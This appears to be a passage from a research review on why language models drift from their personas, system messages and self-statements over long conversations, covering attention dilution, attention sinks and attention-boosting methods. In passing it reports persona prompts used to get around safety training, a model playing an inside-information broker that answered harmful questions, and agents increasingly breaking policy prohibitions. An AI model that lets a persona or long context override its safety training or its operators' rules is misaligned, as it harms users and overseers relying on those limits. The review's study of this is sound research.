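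The default also limited the characters. Where the card called for crossing a line, the character did something milder 20% of the time. One villain, Isolde, confirmed in every interview that no moral restraint came before her supremacy, but when faced with a decision she backed down, just as the model did without her card. This wasn't a return to the default over time, since the card was in the prompt. The default can partly override a persona from the first reply, so a decay curve should start from the behavior the persona produces rather than the behavior it describes.

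### Drifting away with no persona at all

If behavior always returned to the trained default, a model given no persona should stay there. Lu and colleagues tested this by measuring how close a model's internal vectors are to those of its default character.

They had each of three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, using five different system messages per role. For every role, they averaged the model's internal vectors over the answers that a judge considered fully in character. They did the same for the default character. The *Assistant Axis* $v$ is the default average minus the average of the $R$ role vectors, and the position $a_t$ of a reply is how far its own average vector $\bar h_t$ extends along that axis:

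$$v=\bar h_{\text{default}}-\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r,\qquad a_t=\frac{\bar h_t\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A higher position on the axis means a more assistant-like reply. When the researchers pushed the vectors away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed other identities. Pushing them toward that end made the models give fewer harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get around their safety training.

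The drift results described earlier come from 100 conversations for each of four subjects, with no system message and another model playing the user. In all three models, and with each of three simulated users, behavior was stable in conversations about coding and writing and drifted in those about therapy and philosophy. Replies were assistant-like when users requested a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation, and became less so when users disclosed distress, asked for a particular literary voice, or pressed the model to describe its own experience.

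The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. If the latest message matters more than the model's previous position, as Lu and colleagues conclude, a single coding question in a therapy conversation should return the model to its trained default immediately. But a message about someone's grief probably comes from a conversation that has been like therapy throughout, so these statistics can't separate the effect of the latest message from the effect of everything before it. Inserting one coding question into a therapy conversation would test this more directly.

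One of their examples does show a return to the default. A user's first message told Qwen 3 32B to be a broker of inside information, and its position on the axis dropped. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, while practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, raised it. The model consistently answered the earlier harmful questions, but after enough practical questions it was back in its usual range and refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeat runs. This is only one conversation, but it fits the faster loss of character that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found in task dialogues.

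Like any single reference, the axis is limited: a low position shows that a model has left its default but not which character it has adopted. The axis could also fail to detect that a model has stopped following a self-description such as "I am calm and methodical", because calm and methodical behavior is already close to the assistant end.

Coding doesn't guarantee stability either, as the shifts that Ding and colleagues found in long coding sessions show.

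### The pull of a conversation partner

In their debates, Ko and Geiping used a system message to tell each model to support or oppose a claim. After every turn, they asked the models for their own position on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward the middle from both sides. Some GPT models told to oppose the claim ended up more supportive, and Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout.

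Either the partner or the trained default could explain these results, since an opposing partner and a moderate default would both pull a model toward the middle. Grok leaned toward support even in debates without assigned sides, so its firmness as a supporter doesn't show that the instruction lasted. Pairing models assigned to the same side would separate the two explanations. If a model assigned to oppose still softened when its partner also opposed, the partner's position could not be the reason.

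The researchers also measured how far a model's final reply moved toward its partner. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the embeddings of the final replies when models A and B each debate themselves, and $m_A$ the embedding of A's final reply when it debates B. The pull on A is

$$\alpha_A=\frac{(m_A-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

An $\alpha_A$ of 0 means no movement toward the partner, and 1 means moving all the way. The averages ranged from 0.266 for Claude Haiku to 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano. But random variation in $s_A$ affects both factors in the numerator, which pushes $\alpha_A$ up. If all three vectors were random draws from the same distribution, $\alpha_A$ would average about 0.5 even if the models had no influence on each other. Claude Haiku's score is therefore not evidence that its partners moved it.

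A second measure doesn't have this problem. The final replies of two different models were on average 23.6% closer together when the models debated each other than when each debated itself. Some of this is because two replies in the same debate discuss the same points, but that is still an influence of the conversation. The result agrees with the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that a chatbot began to follow its partner's instructions.

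Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, compared models' answers before and after a conversation or a long text. The models had no persona and gave their first answers in an empty context, so any change is a change from the trained default. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool or action implied an opinion.

| Model and activity | Stated opinions that changed | Actions that changed |
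|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5, persuasion with information | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, persuasion with information | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Grok 4, reading political texts | 27.2% | 23.3% |

The debates and persuasion lasted ten rounds and were about moral dilemmas and safety questions. The protocol has no neutral conversation of equal length for comparison, so some answers may have changed by chance or because the context was longer. The changes after reading are more convincing evidence that content influences answers, since models' stated opinions generally moved toward the politics of the text.

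Stated opinions and actions also changed at different speeds in persuasion tests of 2 to 10 rounds. Opinions shifted early, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. An estimate of how long an influence lasts would again depend on which of the two is measured.

The influence doesn't seem to depend on a few key sentences. After reading conservative books, Grok 4 changed its stated opinion in 90% of cases. It did so just as often when Geng and colleagues masked the 200 sentences most relevant to each question, and when they gave it only the 50 most relevant sentences. They measured the changes immediately after the reading and did not test how long they lasted.

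### Which pull is stronger

Models thus seem to return to their default in some studies and to follow the conversation away from it in others. These are compatible, because the behavior at turn $t$ is always the sum of three parts:

$$B_{\text{with}}(t)=b_0+\bigl[B_{\text{without}}(t)-b_0\bigr]+\bigl[B_{\text{with}}(t)-B_{\text{without}}(t)\bigr]$$

Here $b_0$ is the fresh default, the first bracket is the shift that the conversation would cause without the statement, and the second is the effect of the statement. In the third row of the museum table, the sum is 47 − 17 + 15 = 45. Decay means that the second bracket shrinks toward zero, but the model then returns to its default only if the first is also close to zero.

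Ordinary tasks encourage a model to return to its trained default, because requests for a recipe, an edit or an explanation are what assistants get most of the time. Task dialogues therefore can't show whether a model would return without that encouragement. The interviews by Luz de Araujo and colleagues are better evidence that it would, because every question was addressed to the character and the models still gradually took up the default's wording. Many of the questions would suit any job interview, which may have made the vampire character blander but wouldn't make it describe itself as an AI.

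A model returns to its trained default more slowly when the conversation is about the character, and an anchor next to each reply can prevent the return for at least as long as the *ANIMASK* replays lasted. Emotional conversations, questions about the model's inner life, persuasive partners and long one-sided texts all make a model more likely to move away from the default. The behavior also depends on the model, with large differences between GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

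It is less clear how quickly a model returns to its default after such a conversation. The broker example suggests that practical questions can restore the default within one conversation. In *Beyond Small Talk*, however, most effects of a user's personal disclosures were still detectable after four turns of shallow talk. The tendency to return may be quite weak, so that it takes a lot of ordinary conversation to offset a little of the kind that shifts the model away from its default.

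None of these studies tracked the effect of a sentence the model wrote about itself. To test this, an experimenter could put either "I always tell people when I'm unsure" or a neutral sentence in the model's first reply, then continue with 40 turns of either travel planning or confident argument from the user. Asking the same museum question in all four conversations and in a fresh chat would show how the answers after the self-description differ from those after the neutral sentence and from the model's default. Adding ten turns of travel planning after the argument would then show whether the model returns to its default or continues to sound as certain as the user.

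## Testing attention dilution as the cause

The most common explanation for decay is dilution, the shrinking share of attention that a statement receives as more text follows it. *StateGate* (2026), which proposes a way to make AI agents keep to their rules, formalizes this as an assumption that the chance of an agent acting on any one statement falls to zero as the context grows without limit. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes dilution only as a hypothesis about one contributing cause. If dilution is the cause, length alone weakens a self-statement's effect, whatever the conversation is about, and giving the statement more attention should restore that effect.

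### How fast the share shrinks

Suppose a self-statement has $P$ tokens, $i$ more tokens follow it, and attention falls equally on all of them. The statement then receives

$$\text{share}=\frac{P}{P+i}$$

If attention is spread evenly over all tokens, a 40-token statement gets 40/440 of it, or about 9%, after 400 more tokens, and 40/40,040, or about 0.1%, after 40,000. This decline has no fixed half-life, because the share takes another 440 tokens to halve after the first 400, but another 40,040 after the first 40,000.

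Dilution reduces the self-description's share most in the early turns, so the decline can easily look as if it has stopped. If each turn adds 200 tokens, the share is 17% after one turn, 4.8% after four and 2.4% after eight. Dongre and colleagues found that drift stayed within a range over eight turns, which is compatible with a share that keeps shrinking.

The formula leaves out any text before the statement. If a system message and a question take up 1,000 tokens and attention is even, the 40-token statement starts with 3.8% of the attention (40/1,040) and has 2.8% (40/1,440) after 400 more tokens. A self-statement that follows a long system message would therefore start weaker but lose proportionally less over the next few replies. An experimenter could test this by changing only the length of the system message.

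Trained models don't attend evenly. Raising a token's score by $c$ multiplies its weight, relative to the other tokens, by $e^c$. If every token of the statement scores $c$ higher than every later token, the share becomes

$$\frac{Pe^{c}}{Pe^{c}+i}$$

With $c=6.9$, each token of the statement counts about 1,000 times as much as a later one, and the statement's share after 40,000 tokens is 50% instead of 0.1%. After 400,000 tokens, it falls to 9%. A constant advantage therefore only postpones dilution, here by a factor of 1,000. Later text can also have an advantage. When the user asks about a museum in Lyon, the word "museum" may well score higher than "unsure".

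### Attention sinks

Trained models also give a lot of attention to tokens that have nothing to do with the question. An *attention sink* is a token, usually the first in the context, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the first token sometimes gets 20% to 50% of all attention, even when it only marks the start of the text. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, so the model learns to put the surplus where it does no harm. The first token is convenient for this because every later token can attend to it, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out.

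Attention sinks may be useful. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which tokens absorb so much information from one another that their vectors become hard to tell apart. Sink strength varies within a model. *Surgery* (2026) reports a strong sink in one head of layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in a head of layer 1.

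A sink that always takes 40% of a head's attention would cut the statement's share after 400 tokens from 9% to about 5.5%, but the share would still decline in the same way. The sink is a bigger problem when comparing the system message with a self-statement in the first reply. The first token usually sits at or just before the start of the system message, so a count of attention to the system message may include the sink, while a count for the self-statement would not. The system message could then seem to hold attention much better than the self-statement, even if the extra attention carried none of the message's content.

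A sink at the first token can't carry a later self-statement, because the model computes that token's vector without access to anything after it. Sinks may still carry other information. *BOS Summary* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, cites recent work arguing that a sink encodes global information and affects the output.

### Measuring attention to the system message

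In 2024, Li and colleagues made an early direct measurement of attention during conversations. They generated 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B and tracked one attention head, the 11th in layer 24. At each new token, they added up that head's attention weights on all the tokens of the system message, which they had written themselves.

Li and colleagues found that the system message's share of attention stayed almost constant within each reply but dropped sharply between replies. Simple dilution would not produce this pattern. If the system message had 100 tokens, every later message had 200, and attention were spread evenly, the share would fall from 33% to 20% during the first reply, then to 14% over the user's next message. More of the loss would happen while the model was writing, when Li and colleagues saw almost none.

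They proposed a geometric explanation. In a simplified transformer, they proved that if the system message's vectors lie in a narrow cone, and attention keeps vectors inside that cone, everything the model then writes stays close to the cone. The vectors of a user's words can point in other directions, so each user message widens the cone, and the system message makes up a smaller share of it.

This fits the plateaus and drops, but the theory describes the directions of vectors and doesn't calculate attention weights. One of its results also treats the user's words as random directions, though the researchers acknowledge that real messages aren't random. That result needs at least four tokens per dimension to guarantee that the words fill the whole space. For LLaMA2-chat-70B, which has 8,192 dimensions, that is over 32,000 tokens, about eight times what fits in its context window.

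If user messages do cause the drops, a self-statement would lose little attention during a long reply and much more during an exchange of short messages with the same total length. That would be a reason to measure its lifetime in user turns. However, the evidence comes from one attention head in one small model, and Li and colleagues measured instruction drift in a different model, LLaMA2-chat-70B. They say their observation shows only that attention decay and instruction drift occur together.

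They also compared LLaMA2-7B with its chat version, which had further training on human feedback. The chat version gave a larger share of its attention to the system message, but that share still fell from round to round.

### Forcing the share back up

To go beyond this correlation, Li and colleagues changed the attention weights directly. Their method, *split-softmax*, takes the total weight $\pi$ on the system message and raises it to a power $k$ between 0 and 1. Where $\alpha_j$ is the original weight on token $j$ and the first $P$ tokens are the system message, the new weights are

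$$\alpha'_j=\frac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_j\ \ (j\le P),\qquad \alpha'_j=\frac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_j\ \ (j>P)$$

With $k=0.5$, a system message's share of 4% becomes 20%, and each token outside the system message keeps 83% of its weight. A share of 1% becomes 10%, so the boost is proportionally larger when the system message has lost more attention. The new weights still sum to 1, and tokens within each group keep their relative weights.

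The researchers tested this on LLaMA2-chat-70B in 16-turn conversations, using 20 ordered pairs made from five system messages. They also measured how much accuracy the model lost on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the questions inserted partway through the conversation. They compared split-softmax with two alternatives at equal loss of accuracy. One repeats the system message before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system message and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

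Split-softmax matched or beat the better alternative at keeping the model following its instructions, depending on how much accuracy the researchers were willing to give up. So extra attention to an instruction makes a model follow it more. But the advantage was mostly at the start of the conversation, and repetition worked better in later rounds. If lost attention were the whole problem, restoring it should have helped most at the end. Repetition may have worked better later because it also places the instruction closer to the reply, while split-softmax leaves it where it was.

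### How the difference between two prompts fades

Attention weights show which parts of a text a model attends to, but not what information it takes from them. In an October 2026 study, Xiang measured the effect of earlier text by placing two different openings before an identical continuation, as in the recorded-conversation test described earlier. Xiang tracked how much the model's internal vectors still differed as the continuation went on.

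One pair of openings differs only in whether it is raining or snowing in Paris. Other pairs are paraphrases, translations or unrelated sentences. Xiang wrote some of the pairs and took the rest from public collections. There were 100 pairs of each kind, and passages from Wikipedia followed the openings. None of the openings is a self-description. The main tests also had no turns or roles, because the models were trained only to continue text, not to chat.

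For openings $x$ and $x'$ and a shared continuation $c$, the difference at distance $t$ is

$$\delta(t)=\lVert h(x'c,\,t)-h(xc,\,t)\rVert,\qquad \delta(t)\propto t^{-\alpha}$$

where $h$ is the vector after a given layer, averaged over 16 tokens. The exponent $\alpha$ gives the speed of the decline. If the difference shrank exactly as fast as the opening's share under even attention, $\alpha$ would approach 1. Xiang estimated it from the part of the difference that was the same across eight continuations, at distances that doubled from 16 tokens up to 1,024 or 2,048.

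| Model | First layer, untrained | First layer, trained | Last layer measured, untrained | Last layer measured, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 0.95 | – | 0.55 |

Beyond the first few layers, the exponents in trained models were mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. Untrained networks with random weights lost the difference more slowly, with exponents of about 0.2 to 0.5. This is surprising, since one might expect training to teach a model to hold on to its instructions.

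With an exponent of 0.6, the difference halves each time the distance grows by a factor of about 3.2, and a hundredfold increase in distance leaves $100^{-0.6}$, or about 6%, of it. Over the same increase, an exponent of 0.55 leaves 8%, and 0.7 leaves 4%. Some of this decline occurs because the difference's direction changes from one continuation to another. In the deeper layers of Pythia-160m, the overall size of the difference shrank a little more slowly, with exponents of 0.52 to 0.57.

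In some comparisons, the type of change hardly affected how fast its effect faded. In the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. The unrelated sentences made a bigger difference at first, but it faded at almost the same rate. If self-statements behave similarly, a more emphatic one would start with more influence but lose it about as fast. Paraphrases were an exception, with an exponent of 0.59.

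A trace of 6% doesn't mean that 6% of the effect on behavior remains. A small difference in vectors can change a close decision but not a clear one. Using an identical continuation also removes any influence the opening would have had on what the model wrote next. The model's own continuation can preserve some of the opening's properties, such as its language.

### Direct reading and relay

Even if the opening's share of attention falls roughly as $1/t$, the difference in deeper layers fades more slowly because of *relay*, influence that reaches a later token through an intermediate one that has already absorbed it. In the museum conversation, the model may attend to "unsure" while processing the word "Lyon" at turn 5, which changes the vector for "Lyon". When the model attends to "Lyon" at turn 50, it picks up some of the influence of "unsure" without attending to "unsure" itself.

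Relay can't happen in the first layer because the continuation's tokens are still identical in both versions there. The difference in that layer comes only from direct reading, which explains why the first-layer exponents in trained models are close to 1.

Xiang separated the two routes by splitting each attention head's output into the part that came from the opening and the part that came from the continuation. In untrained Pythia-160m, relay through the continuation accounted for 73% to 97% of the squared difference at the end of the text in layers 2 to 11, and it barely faded. After 512 training steps, the relayed part faded with exponents of 0.38 to 0.52, so the model lost the difference faster.

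By the end of training, the direct and relayed parts point in partly opposite directions, so their sum can fade faster than either part. In layers 6 to 11, the direct part has an exponent of about 0.4 and the relayed part about 0.2, but their sum has an exponent of over 0.6. For example, if the parts start at 10 and −4 and later shrink to 5 and −3, their sum drops from 6 to 2. The sum loses two thirds of its size, while neither part loses more than half. The analysis therefore can't show how much of the fading in a fully trained model comes from dilution and how much from weaker relay.

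The same analysis shows why attention weights alone can mislead. The weights predicted the fading only around steps 512 to 1,000, because they didn't capture the relay before that and were dominated by sinks afterward. A weight of 0.40 on a sink contributes nothing to the difference between the two versions if the sink is the same in both, while a weight of 0.02 on "unsure" can contribute a lot. For the same reason, the single-head curve in the 2024 study is weak evidence about influence.

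Attention sinks don't seem to have started the fading, at least in Pythia-160m. The big increase in the exponents came between steps 128 and 512, after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens of training. At step 1,000, the first token still received at most 0.3% of the attention.

### What the theorem proves

Xiang also proved a limit on how long the difference can last. For a model with $L$ layers and an opening of $P$ tokens,

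$$\delta(t)\le C\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $C$ depends on the model's weights but not on $t$ or $P$. The $1/t$ comes from dilution. The logarithm comes from relay, which can slow the decline but can't stop it. So if the text that follows is fixed, the opening's influence must eventually go to zero.

The proof requires that attention scores stay within fixed limits, since a token whose score kept growing could keep its share of attention indefinitely. Scores stay within such limits in the standard design that Xiang considers because each layer rescales its input. The proof also requires that the vectors never get too close to zero before the rescaling, because dividing by a tiny length would greatly magnify a tiny difference. Xiang checked this for the texts in the experiments but didn't prove it for all texts. The theorem doesn't cover models in which each token attends only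 to a limited stretch of recent text, or models that raise their attention scores as the context grows.

The theorem has no practical use at ordinary lengths because it is informative only when $t$ is much greater than $Pe^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a token gives. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, $\Delta$ was typically 17 to 18. For a 40-token statement, $40\times e^{17}$ is about a billion tokens, a thousand times the largest context windows mentioned earlier. The measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 therefore neither confirm nor contradict the theorem.

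The evidence for dilution is stronger in untrained networks. Xiang solved a simple model in which attention is perfectly even and each layer passes on a fixed proportion of the difference. The model closely reproduced the curves for all 15 layers measured in untrained Pythia-1b. No comparable model exists for trained networks.

### Cancelling the dilution

Xiang then tried to stop the fading by adding a bonus to the opening's attention scores that grows with the length of the text:

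$$s'_{q,j}=s_{q,j}+\gamma\ln\frac{q+1}{P}$$

Here $q+1$ is the number of tokens so far and $\gamma$ is the strength of the bonus. At full strength ($\gamma=1$), the bonus multiplies the weight of each token in a 40-token opening by 11 after 400 more tokens and by about 1,000 after 40,000. If attention were otherwise spread evenly, the opening would keep roughly half of it, however long the text became.

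In untrained Pythia-160m, the full boost cut the exponent in the last measured layer from 0.35 to 0.06, so the fading almost stopped. In the trained model, it fell from 0.65 to 0.25. When Xiang tuned the boost separately for each attention head, the exponent dropped to −0.01, and in other layers it became clearly negative, meaning the opening's influence grew with distance.

A boost this large might also change the result just by disrupting the model. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation. Xiang measured the disruption in both cases by the increase in *perplexity*, which is higher the worse a model predicts real text.

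| Strength | Exponent, opening boosted | Perplexity | Exponent, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | +7.1% | 0.59 | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

At half strength, the placebo did almost nothing here, while boosting the opening clearly slowed the fading. At full strength, the placebo had 30% as much effect as the real boost in this layer and about half as much in layer 6. Xiang's explanation is that the placebo tokens, which come right after the opening, have already absorbed some of its influence and relay it. This is plausible, but tokens from later in the continuation would have made a cleaner placebo. The boost tuned for each head stopped the fading completely, but it raised perplexity by at least 140%, so the model was hardly working normally.

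Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Giving half of all attention to an opening would probably preserve its influence whatever had weakened it. The test does show that the opening's information is still available in the context and that attention can retrieve it.

### Does the boost change behavior?

Xiang also tested the boost on chat models, with a system message that told them to answer only in French. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote 2,048 tokens entirely in French in 31% of samples without the boost and in 94% with a half-strength boost. For the 1.5B version, the figure rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%.

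As a side effect, the boost made the larger model discuss its instruction more often. The share of outputs that did so in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. An assistant with a boosted self-statement might similarly keep saying that it always tells people when it's unsure, without flagging doubts any more often.

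Another test avoided the forced length by using eight-turn conversations in which the user wrote in English and kept asking for the next chapter of a story. Without a boost, 78% of the conversations stayed in French throughout. The figures were 84% and 91% with two growing boosts, and 84% and 88% with constant boosts of the same average strength. Each condition had only 32 conversations, so the best result is an improvement of about four conversations, which could easily be chance.

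If dilution caused the lapses, we might expect a boost that grows with dilution to work better than a constant one. It didn't clearly work better, and in the single-turn test the constant boost worked as well for the 1.5B model and made it talk about the instruction less. But eight turns may be too few to tell the two boosts apart, because at a strength of 0.25, an eightfold increase in length multiplies the weights by only about 1.7. Xiang concludes that extra attention to the instruction helps and that the shape of the correction doesn't matter.

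### Larger models and longer contexts

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Xiang's measurements in a larger model. Xiang's largest model had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the longest distance tested was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. Extrapolating from these results is risky. In trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, the fading slowed in every layer over the last doubling of distance, and the first layer's exponent over that range was only 0.24. Xiang traced the first-layer slowdown to attention that swings about 30% above and below the $1/t$ curve, so the fading might speed up again at greater distances.

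*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) tested attention boosting on seven larger models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The method checks how much attention the instructions get at each step and raises it whenever it falls below 10%. In five-turn conversations, accuracy at following instructions fell by 18.2% on average without the method and by 9.3% with it. For Granite 3.1 8B, the drop shrank from 22.1% to 6.3%. This is the best evidence that maintaining attention to instructions helps models of a more realistic size keep following them, but five turns is short, and the result doesn't establish that attention fell because the conversations grew longer.

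Boosting attention to an instruction can strengthen it even when it has not faded. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) added a constant to the instruction's attention scores in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On tests of an assigned AI persona, success rose from 0.860 with the instruction alone to 0.925. All of the study's tests were single questions right after the instruction, so the improvement can't have come from undoing decay. Too much attention causes its own problems, though. The researchers also tried the type of method that guarantees the instruction at least 10% of the attention, with higher minimums. At 40%, a model told to be sad and asked to define art expressed deep sadness and never discussed art.

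*Production and Perception in LLMs* (Marklová, Milička et al., 2026) measured how long an opening continues to affect the output probabilities of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A model wrote a poem in response to a request such as "Please write a poem about a hedgehog". The researchers then recalculated the probability of each word as if the user had supplied the poem and asked for a rating. The two sets of probabilities differed most at the start and became more similar as the poem went on.

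For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers fitted an exponential decline with a half-life of about 84 tokens and a floor near zero. In this fit, the difference halved between tokens 10 and 100, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of only about 0.3. With other wordings of the two requests, the half-life ranged from 12 to 77 tokens, often with a much higher floor. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the difference stayed above the level produced by merely rephrasing the original request. So the early decline also appears in these larger models, but 100 tokens of poetry can't establish its shape.

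### What length can't explain

If dilution were the only cause, gaps of equal length would weaken early text equally. But in the user-profile experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the profile lost much more of its effect during talk with the same user than during math and science of the same length. Redundancy probably explains only part of the difference.

The profile also kept more of its effect on behavior than dilution would suggest, with 56% left after the math and science. If attention were spread evenly, a 100-token profile would get 0.3% of it after the 32,000-token gap. Even with an exponent of 0.6, the trace at 32,000 tokens would be about 3% as strong as at 100 tokens. Larger chat models may be much better than Xiang's at finding relevant early text, or a small trace may be enough to change an answer.

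Xiang found that content also matters inside the models. The deep layers of trained models usually lost the opening's influence more slowly when the sentences of the continuation were shuffled. In the last measured layer of Pythia-1b, shuffling lowered the exponent for a one-word change from 0.60 to 0.48 without changing the text's length. Coherent text may give the model more useful recent material to attend to, but Xiang did not test this explanation.

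*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) gives dilution a larger role than its results seem to support. The AI agents it studied received a policy document near the start of a conversation. As the conversation grew, they increasingly broke the document's prohibitions but mostly kept following its requirements. The paper attributes the violations mainly to dilution. But if the prohibitions and requirements are in the same document, nearly the same distance back in the conversation, dilution should weaken both.

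The paper's rival explanation is that following a requirement makes an agent more likely to follow it again. Each time an agent does what the policy requires, its reply becomes a new example to copy, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no visible example. The paper argues that this explanation is incomplete, because one model, Nemotron, followed one requirement only 57% to 80% of the time despite having its own examples to copy. It concludes that its design can't determine whether such copying keeps agents following the requirements.

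Self-statements differ in the same way. An assistant that says "I always tell people when I'm unsure" adds a new example to the transcript each time it says it is unsure. An assistant that says "I have no preferences" mostly adds no visible examples by following that statement, so its behavior may depend much more on the original sentence and be more affected by dilution.

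## Testing whether the statement is still present but no longer followed

Suppose the assistant wrote "I always tell people when I'm unsure" in its first reply, and at turn 50 it states a museum's opening hours without expressing any uncertainty. The model may have lost access to the earlier sentence, even though it is still in the context window, or it may have access to it and not use it. The answer about the museum looks the same in both cases.

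Three tests help to tell whether the statement has been lost or is still present but unused. In a recall test, researchers copy the conversation and ask the assistant in the copy what it said about itself. A blocking test stops later tokens from attending to the statement. A swapping test replaces the statement's content, for example with "I always give a straight answer", to see whether the behavior changes to match. The table combines the recall and blocking tests.

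| Can the model repeat the sentence? | Does blocking the sentence change the behavior? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The sentence still influences the behavior |
| Yes | No | The model can read the sentence but doesn't use it, or later text has made it redundant |
| No | Yes | The sentence influences the behavior, although the model can't report it |
| No | No | The model has lost access to the sentence |

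### Asking the model to repeat it

Models nearly always pass recall tests. Kruthof counted a restatement of the research brief as correct if it was at least 80% accurate, and all 1,423 complete restatements passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro initially averaged 81.2% accuracy, but 166 of its 228 answers had reached the output limit. With a higher limit, it scored 100%.

When the user pressed for changes, the share of runs in which the same models broke a constraint from the brief that they could restate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, according to the Opus judge. Most of these breaches were mild, and in 91.1% of the runs the judge rated a constraint as stretched rather than clearly violated. Every model passed the recall test, so recall can't explain the differences between them.

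Kruthof notes that the brief is still in the context when the model gets the recall question, so the test shows only that the model can read the constraints on request. The question's wording also helps the model find the earlier statement. "What did you say about being unsure?" contains the word "unsure", which the attention heads can match, whereas a question about opening hours contains no similar cue.

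A model that breaks a rule it can restate hasn't always stopped using it. In the follow-up by Zhu and Yuan, six models at turn 50 could restate every numerical rule but broke 5 of 24. All five failures involved counting something in the reply. A model that aims for exactly 50 words and writes 57 is using the rule but miscounting.

Their persona failures look more like cases where the statement was still present but no longer followed. Models slipped into a generic assistant voice while still remembering the persona, and 71% of these failures followed an emotionally charged message from the user. But the main study has only 79 failures across five kinds of rule. To pass, a reply had to follow the rule and also answer the question well, so some of those failures may be replies that followed the rule but answered poorly.

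### Blocking the sentence

An experimenter blocks a token by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which then gives it zero weight and divides the attention among the other tokens. In the invented example from the start of this report, "unsure" had a weight of 0.665, and the head's push toward hedging was 0.714. With "unsure" blocked, the weights of "Lyon" and "is" rise to 0.731 and 0.269, and the push drops to 0.731 × 0.2 = 0.146.

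The result of blocking attention to the statement depends on which later tokens the block applies to. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, stops only the last token before the answer from attending to the question. That token can still get the question's content through the tokens in between, so this block measures only the effect of attending to the question directly. Stopping every later token from attending to the statement cuts off the indirect route too.

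Even a broad block leaves any later expressions of doubt in place for the model to copy.

### What users said about restaurants and hotels

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck used both blocking and swapping on eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The conversations come from two public collections in which users look for restaurants, hotels and similar services. A user might ask for somewhere cheap, and several turns later the model has to write a database query that includes the price range. The early text is a user's requirement, not the model's description of itself.

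The blocking test used about 1,190 cases per model, each involving a value that the user had stated at least three turns earlier and the system had not repeated. Without a block, the models chose the correct value in 47.3% to 60.5% of cases. With a broad block on the place where the user had stated the value, accuracy fell to between 20.2% and 23.9%. Blocking other text of the same length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

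The block mainly affected which value the model chose. Dokme and Heck also trained another kind of *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to detect which requirements the model was treating as active. The classifier's output hardly changed under the block. In the restaurant example, the model would still represent that the user had set a price range but would often get the range wrong.

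Just before the query, the classifiers could tell fairly well which requirements were active, but they identified the exact value only 18% to 31% of the time. They identified it 96% to 99% of the time at the place where the user had stated it, and 62% to 94% of the time at the point where the requirement's name, such as "price", appeared in the query. The models seem to look up many values when they need them, rather than carrying them forward from turn to turn.

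However, a classifier's failure is weak evidence that the model has lost the information. When a conversation mentioned two values for the same requirement, the classifiers could barely tell which one was current, but Llama-70B still chose correctly in 82% of the cases that its classifier got wrong.

For the swapping test, Dokme and Heck took the internal vectors at the original value and replaced them with vectors from a conversation in which the user had asked for something else. They then compared the log-probabilities of the substitute value $v_b$ and the original value $v_a$:

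$$m=\ln P(v_b)-\ln P(v_a)$$

In Llama-70B, the average margin went from −4.9 to +4.3, or from odds of about 140 to 1 for the original value to about 77 to 1 for the substitute. The sign reversed in all eight models, and the share of answers giving the substitute rose from about 10% to between 57% and 67%. Inserting random vectors, or the right vectors in the wrong place, did not reverse the sign. So the content of the early text determined the answer, and the blocking result was not just a side effect of damaging the context.

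### When the user changes a value

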